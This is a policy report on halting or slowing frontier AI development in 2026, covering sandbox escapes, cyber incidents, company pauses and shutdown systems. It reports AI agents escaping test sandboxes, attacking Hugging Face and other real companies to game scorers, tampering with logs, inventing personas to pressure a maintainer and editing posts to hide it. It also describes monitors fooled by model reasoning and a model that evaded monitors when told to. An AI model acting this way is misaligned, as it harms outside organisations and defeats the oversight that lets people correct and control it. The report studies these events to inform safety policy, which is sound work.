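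Some Chinese proposals come closer to a way of slowing or halting development. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework for managing risks that include cyberattack ability. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for more protection, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, had promised in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release, and five more joined an updated version the following July. Zhang and colleagues think measures to prevent catastrophes during development are still underdeveloped, and they want regulators to require developers to set danger thresholds in advance.

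This record makes it harder to argue that Beijing would never discuss catastrophic risks, but it is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on training. Beijing may also have reasons to want strong open models to keep being released. The House Homeland Security Committee describes their distribution as a deliberate, state-funded strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a Chinese company will sometimes hold back a model because of its hacking ability, though only briefly and on its own terms.

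### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

Before the September 2026 summit between the United States and China, their official talks on AI had been modest. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced a limit on training or access for inspectors to a data centre.

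An incident hotline would require much less of the two governments than MIRI's agreement, because neither would have to slow down or admit inspectors. It would be most useful in an emergency like the Hugging Face break-in. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it. American officials could call to explain that it was an accident and say which machines to disconnect. The call would help only if they admitted the accident quickly and Beijing believed them.

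A hotline would do little to verify a slowdown, since a country training a model in secret would not report it. It also works only if both sides are willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

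## Whether a system that finds flaws can be contained

A hotline between governments would matter most if AI companies can't keep their systems inside the tests they run. Companies train and test AI systems in sandboxes, computing environments that software seals off from the internet and from the company's other machines. A system that finds flaws in software may find one in its own sandbox, even if nobody asked it to get out. The argument has five steps:

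1. Software forms the boundary around an AI system while its developer trains and tests it.
2. Software usually contains flaws that nobody has found yet.
3. A system that is good enough at finding and exploiting flaws can therefore get out.
4. Some systems that can get out will do so without permission and harm people outside.
5. A developer therefore can't count on a sandbox to protect outsiders from such a system.

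Steps 1 to 3 cover only what a system can do, while step 4 is a claim about how it would behave. Step 4 would be true of a system whose aims conflicted with its developer's, such as one that tried to avoid being shut down. It would also be true of a reckless system, one that pursued its task by any route it found, whatever the harm. Recklessness is enough for the argument and is easier to believe, because developers reward models for completing tasks.

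Step 3 isn't certain either. A sandbox can be much simpler than a browser and so have fewer flaws. Mythos Preview failed to exploit one virtual machine monitor, a kind of software that many sandboxes rely on. But developers run many copies of a model at once. If each of 30,000 copies independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 95%.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

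In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could write exploits. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a known vulnerability and must break into a program using only that vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, and it meant to keep tens of thousands of agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

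Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents looked for ways to cheat rather than give up. They worked out how to leave each other messages, and they used a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's testing environment to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

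The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to its customers seems to have been small. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had affected unrelated models or datasets, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

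OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. In early July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company fixed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Within days, agents found a different flaw and got out.

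Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It did not, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks without attacking anyone. The investigators also found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in.

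OpenAI's report describes "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The report also shows that the tendency to cheat was not rare, even if the scenario was. Cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the research model, and OpenAI had sometimes rewarded it by accident.

OpenAI did not let the outside investigators question the research model, and the agreed scope of their investigation left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. They had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

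### Tests with an open connection

In the incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI, the systems already had internet access, so they did not have to break out. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its test records and eventually found four cases. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise built by the testing firm Irregular. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

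| Claude model | What it did | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository | 15 systems ran it, and the model got into a security firm's database |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | The company, whose user data it copied and whose records it deleted |
| Internal research model | Looked for other targets, broke into one, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real | One unrelated company |
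| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task | Outside organisations that Anthropic has not named |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three incidents and called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that its target was a real company and had attacked it anyway. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and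 acted recklessly. It found no sign that they had coordinated, tried to evade oversight or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

Meta announced a similar case on 5 August. During a cybersecurity test, one of its models exploited a flaw in an outside service and broke into another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular, which had run this test too, said the cause was the error Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

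The Google case dates from May but became public only in September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Gemini was taking another Irregular test when it used guessed or exposed passwords to get into systems at three companies. Google's Heather Adkins said the model thought the targets were within the test's scope and stopped each time it realised they were real. This is the company's own account, which is weaker evidence than an outside investigation.

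AISI had deliberately left its agents online to measure what they could do with a human attacker's resources. Their task was to find protected information in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the model in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

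AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It concluded that the agents acted this way to complete their task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded.

### Faulty tests, recklessness or misaligned aims

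Some people mainly blame the tests. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos called the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*), and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's first three cases. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Irregular's configuration error left the connection open at three companies. Impossible tasks pushed OpenAI's agents towards cheating, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that its task had no permitted solution. Anthropic believes none of its four cases would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

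But faulty tests can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same test. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Sonnet 5. The size of these differences is uncertain because AISI's samples are small and because, in every harmful run of Anthropic's exercise, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the scenario was fake.

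Training probably explains some of the difference. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. It released the other version, which its staff found much more usable, and now says that leaving out this training was a mistake. It also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat on tasks. The variant attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's ordinary models never did. Both results favour recklessness as the explanation, since a developer could increase or reduce recklessness by changing which behaviour it rewarded.

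The best evidence for misaligned aims comes from OpenAI. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which one would not expect from an agent that cared only about its own task. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the alterations were small tests. But OpenAI reported that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the investigators had different records.

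This conduct also has less alarming explanations. OpenAI trains its models to work together in some settings, which may be why the agents helped each other. In every case where the investigators found an agent's reason for tampering, the agent was trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The AISI agent that edited its posts did try to deceive people, but it did so to finish its exercise.

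Recklessness fits the evidence best overall, and the faulty tests allowed it to cause harm. But recklessness isn't sharply distinct from misaligned aims. OpenAI wanted working exploits, while its agents were pursuing a passing score by any means, so their aim already differed from OpenAI's. Nobody has found that the agents had an aim that would outlast the test, such as gaining power or avoiding replacement.

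That absence is only mildly reassuring, because investigators and monitors rely heavily on what models write in their reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. The model had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor had treated this as true. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record all such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the worst, and had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

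### What the incidents add to the case for a brake

Restricting access to a model keeps criminals from using it, but no criminals were involved in these incidents. A halt or slowdown in AI development meant to prevent such incidents has to cover testing and internal use.

Any rule may have to cover training as well. On 8 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent in an ordinary training run was trying to fill in a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to break through to the internet and failed, though it had not been instructed to attack anything. Other agents did get online during training later that month. A rule that applied only to finished models would have come too late for these incidents.

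Better isolation is the obvious alternative to halting or slowing development. A company can disconnect its tests from the internet, monitor them, and use its own models to look for flaws in the sandbox. That would probably have prevented every case except OpenAI's, in which the agents broke through a boundary that was supposed to hold. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal containment requirements and described such misconfigurations as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Building better isolation takes time, which is a good reason for a temporary stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some work that summer. It's a weaker reason for an indefinite halt, unless each new model can defeat the improved sandbox. OpenAI's failed repair in early July is one piece of evidence that this could happen.

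Isolation is also harder once people use agents for everyday work. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that personal agents share email, chats and documents even when each runs in its own sandbox. An agent could use these to spread harmful instructions to others, like a computer worm. OpenAI's tests suggest that its commercial products are far safer than the July set-up, because ChatGPT's standard instructions and tools could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

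The incidents changed the views of several people who already worked on these risks. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack had surprised her, and called it "a major warning shot". The attack also helped persuade Amodei to call for slower development, and in his botnet forecast he imagines a more capable swarm. Anthropic wrote that its own four cases had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failings could be. It had seen biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but in much milder forms. Until 2026, the evidence for step 4 of the containment argument came mostly from laboratory tests and theory. It now includes cases in which AI systems broke into real companies without anyone telling them to.

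## What happened when brakes were pulled in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its research twice in 2026 after agents got out of their sandboxes. Before either pause, the US government had forced two Anthropic models off the market over a reported weakness in their safeguards.

### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models, with immediate effect, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day.

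The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anyone who got past the safeguards completely could have used Mythos 5's hacking ability.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method fell far short of that. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but the government could have checked this claim fairly easily because those models were already on sale.

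The Commerce Department issued the order under export-control law, which normally restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export", so the order could cover Anthropic's staff in California. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

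The rule was about foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Many people also used the models indirectly. A company might have built Fable 5 into a coding tool that its engineers in India used, or into a program that sent requests automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers that this could break the rules too. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

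The order restricted access by nationality, which was a poor match for the danger. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have exploited the failure as easily as a foreign one. Had Anthropic been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have cut off British hospitals while leaving American criminals with access. It worked as a full recall only because Anthropic couldn't sort them. Anthropic now asks some applicants for its cyber programme for a passport or similar document, so the same order might have a narrower effect on those users today.

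### How Anthropic got its models back

The controls lasted 18 days. During that time Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's description of CAISI's view of the old safeguards is accurate, it is hard to see why a recall was necessary.

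Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore it to some US organisations. In his letter, he credited the company with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on security assessment standards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic was still discussing wider access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's other members in the US and abroad.

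Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.
- It would tell officials quickly about serious ways round its safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry, including a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

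Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of its existing work. But Lutnick's letter suggests that this kind of cooperation helped get the controls lifted, although only the new classifier addressed what Amazon had found.

The repair also inconvenienced users, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse and was refusing basic biology questions.

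### Whether the order was political

Some of the facts fit a political explanation. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Four months later, another part of the same administration took Anthropic's best models off the market over work that the company said GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, would do without any bypass. Lutnick's explanation for letting Fable 5 return was also only partly about security. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "ensure alignment across the US Government and strengthen America's leadership in AI", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Alignment" here seems to mean agreement among officials.

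Other facts count against that explanation. The complaint came from Amazon, which was one of Anthropic's partners. The government also insisted on previewing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, so Anthropic was not the only company under scrutiny. Since April, Anthropic had been working with several departments on the approach behind President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI security. Anthropic called the recall "a misunderstanding".

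Haste explains the order about as well as hostility does. In April Anthropic had said publicly that a model of this class could break into every major operating system. An official who then heard that somebody had got past the safeguards had reason to act before checking the details. The February dispute may still have made officials less willing to call the company before sending a letter. The government could have settled much of the question by publishing its reasons.

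### OpenAI's partial pause in August

OpenAI's first pause was a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could safely resume.

On 7 August OpenAI found a second reason for caution when early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical" cyber ability, a threshold in the company's own safety rules. It therefore required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and jobs that did not yet meet that standard had to wait. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of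 cyber concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave both reasons. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models were aligned. Altman said at the time that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

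The pause was far from total. Smaller training runs continued, as did some of Astra's training and testing in environments that met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those environments first. This partly answers the worry that a pause would also stop the research needed to end it, though the partial pause made this easier.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gave no monetary figure.

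On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. The company had paused work when it suspected the model had this ability, then went ahead after confirming it. Those decisions are consistent if OpenAI's condition for continuing was good enough security. Someone who thinks nobody should build such a model yet would think OpenAI chose the wrong condition for ending the pause.

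Anthropic also paused some training. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it published a 186-page risk report in which it said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause may have lasted only until the safeguards were ready, which would reconcile the two statements. But in mid-August, outsiders could not have known from Anthropic's public position that it had paused anything.

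### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was working on a research question in a training run that the company meant to keep offline. It found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

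The agent seems to have done little harm, since it only asked a chatbot for help, but its escape was a bad result for the controls OpenAI had described a month earlier. The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would surely have applied to an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment, yet the run went on for about two hours longer than that. OpenAI had also designed its new network controls so that a single compromise could not get an agent online, but the September gap suggests that it had not yet achieved this everywhere.

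Detection had become much faster, however. In July, OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. In September, detection took minutes, and most of the delay came after somebody had seen the alert.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and announced a much broader pause than in August. The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company said work would resume after it had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to break its defences). It abandoned the model that had escaped and planned a new training run with more alignment work.

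The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI used the time to find the cause and add independent blocks in two layers of its network, so that a mistake in one layer would no longer be enough to cause the problem again.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, three days before the restart, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. But OpenAI called that an aspiration and offered only initial guidelines. It therefore ended the September pause based on a narrower test, whether it had closed this gap and others like it.

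### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI published its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without internet access, in sandboxes on virtual machines isolated by a network boundary. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weak points. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job and calls security staff.

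OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central shutdown system that the company also built. The system connects to every job that runs a model on the research computers, and it halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The servers that run the models check whether each job still has permission to continue, and the delay occurs because they briefly store the answer to save work. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Because the stop happens on those servers, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to end it.

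If Control Room fails, output also stops, so an attacker or an agent can't keep a job running by disabling Control Room. But a fault in this one central system could interrupt a great deal of harmless research.

The drop from two and a half hours in September to 35 seconds overstates the improvement, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. Control Room would have removed nearly all of the September delay if staff spent most of it looking for a way to end the run, but very little if they spent it deciding whether to. The automatic stop is meant to deal with hesitation, but OpenAI had expected an automatic stop to work in September too. Regular drills on live training runs would be the best evidence that the new one works.

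Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research. Stan reports that a model in general use is harder to shut off, partly because the company may not control every data centre that runs it. Anthropic nonetheless removed two models from sale everywhere within hours in June by refusing requests to them. Refusing requests would not have stopped a thief who had a copy of the weights.

### The three stops compared

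| | June export-control order | OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might reach Critical cyber ability | Agent got online from a training run |
| **Who decided** | US Commerce Department | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **What stopped** | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run; research jobs below the new security standard | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
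| **What continued** | Anthropic's other models | Smaller runs, and work in secured environments | Work on less capable models |
| **Exit condition** | None stated at the start; in practice, a new classifier, CAISI's review and promises of cooperation | Better security for each job; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing |
| **Length** | 18 days | Two weeks for reinforcement learning, longer for other work | 11 days |
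| **Known cost** | Service lost worldwide, then more false alarms | "Great cost and delays"; monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers | One model abandoned; a "competitive cost" of unknown size |

Two months later, when OpenAI proposed shared limits for all developers, it mentioned the competitive disadvantage of stopping, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). None of the costs has a dollar figure, so it's impossible to say whether any of these stops was cheap.

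### Whether an ability alone ever stopped anything

Each of the three stops followed an actual or apparent failure of a safeguard or sandbox, as did Anthropic's pause over the summer. No government or company switched off a running model simply because it was good at finding software flaws. Mythos Preview was the obvious candidate in April, but Anthropic and its partners kept using it.

In its June order, the government was reacting to the failure of a safeguard and to what might get through next time. Anthropic had let US officials help test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and had announced the model's underlying ability at launch, and the government had not stopped the release. It issued the order only after Amazon's report. By Anthropic's account, Amazon had got Fable 5 to do something that weaker models already did for anyone who asked. The ability still mattered, because officials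 would hardly have recalled a weak model over the same bypass.

August is the hardest case for this reading. OpenAI gave Astra's possible cyber ability as a separate reason for slowing down, and some Astra work stopped because of that assessment, even though no Astra model had escaped. The effect was indirect, because the assessment raised the security standard and jobs that fell short had to wait. This also happened less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered that its agents had been attacking another company. Without that incident, OpenAI might have responded as Anthropic did in April, by limiting who could use the model.

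Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what it could do, and in August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for the same reason. Companies sometimes delayed or narrowed a release because of what a model could do, but they stopped training on a large scale only after something had gone wrong. Four stops in four months is a small sample to generalise from, and there may have been others that the companies never announced.

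A sandbox can fail because a model is able to find flaws. The agent that got online in September did so by finding a flaw in OpenAI's network filtering. A company that stops only after such a failure will have had a model use that ability against it at least once. According to Nolan, Roon, a popular AI commentator, welcomed the summer's pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

### Speed, legality and when to resume

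Anthropic's stop was the fastest and least selective. It had both models off within hours of the government's letter, but it had to cut off everyone, including the defenders Mythos 5 was for. Those defenders could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. OpenAI's August review was far more selective because staff examined jobs one at a time, but it was slower, and some jobs were still waiting more than a month after the break-in. A regulator who wanted a stop to be both fast and selective would have to prepare in advance, for example by identifying which users to keep connected.

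Stopping a run quickly also matters more when the agent is more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took 5 hours 18 minutes. An agent working at that pace would have been almost halfway through such an attack when OpenAI's staff ended the September run.

The legal questions are mostly about the June order. Anthropic complied at once and the government withdrew the order within three weeks, so a court had little time to consider whether export-control law allows a recall of this kind. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order did not follow a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if a narrow bypass were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model, because all known safeguards have such weaknesses. That seems right about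 the standard the order implied, although the government never stated its standard. *Fable's Return and Fallout* is more sceptical of government intervention, but also argues that any intervention should follow a predictable process.

OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause. A company that pauses alone also avoids the antitrust problem that an agreement with its rivals could create. TechSpot reported in September that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

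Deciding when to resume was the least developed part of all three stops. The government set no public condition in June, so Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy it. In August, OpenAI made its largest run conditional on more evidence of alignment but did not specify how much would be enough. Its September condition was the most specific, because engineers can check whether they have closed a gap in a network. But that check gives little information about gaps that nobody has found yet. OpenAI had spent much of August strengthening and attacking its own research environments, and an agent still got out on 20 September.

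## What laws, bills and company rules treat as grounds to stop

Companies and officials improvised most of the stops of 2026. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August was partly an exception, because the company was following a rule it had published sixteen months earlier. Other developers have written similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes among their shared features a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability emerges before the company has protections ready. Governments have mostly asked for less, often only a published plan or a report after something has gone wrong.

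### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks model abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as High if the model removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI's rules allow it to keep developing such a model under tighter security, but require safeguards against misuse before release and against misaligned behaviour before its staff use the model on a large scale.

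A model reaches Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI is then to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that this level requires.

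Finding flaws is not enough to meet either threshold. A model that found every flaw in a browser but couldn't exploit any of them would stay below both, unless it could run attacks some other way. That seems sensible, since such a model would mostly help people who repair software. In April, Mythos Preview came close to meeting OpenAI's wording for Critical, if Anthropic's description of the model is taken literally. OpenAI's rules don't apply to Anthropic, so nobody had to decide whether the model met that threshold.

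### How OpenAI classed Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical classification for Astra. OpenAI confirmed that classification on 1 September.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of 41 browser flaws on which Mythos Preview had outperformed its rivals in the spring. Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full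 control of the machine from an ordinary user account.

These expert tests cover one browser and one operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular's testers, who may have used "hardened" differently, reported that Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore seems to have read its threshold cautiously. Its framework allows this because the decision rests on a judgement of all the evidence, not a test score alone. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the same discretion to delay applying it.

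### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI paused the Astra jobs that fell short of its new security requirements and let the others continue. Whether that complied with the framework depends on when the company had "specified" its Critical standards. It had none in April 2025, when it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. By 18 August it had defined stricter rules for its research computers. On 1 September it added that safeguards at this level must stop malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

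OpenAI had written the standards by the time it confirmed the classification, so it can argue that the halt never applied. A critic can point out that OpenAI wrote them while assessing the model they applied to, and that it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the result. The rule is weak because writing down a standard is enough to end the halt, though the framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

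OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards met this second requirement too. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting security systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

The monitoring results were worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. So OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depended more on the model behaving well and less on the company catching it if it didn't. OpenAI had warned in the framework in 2025 that a model able to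 get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's checks on every other risk.

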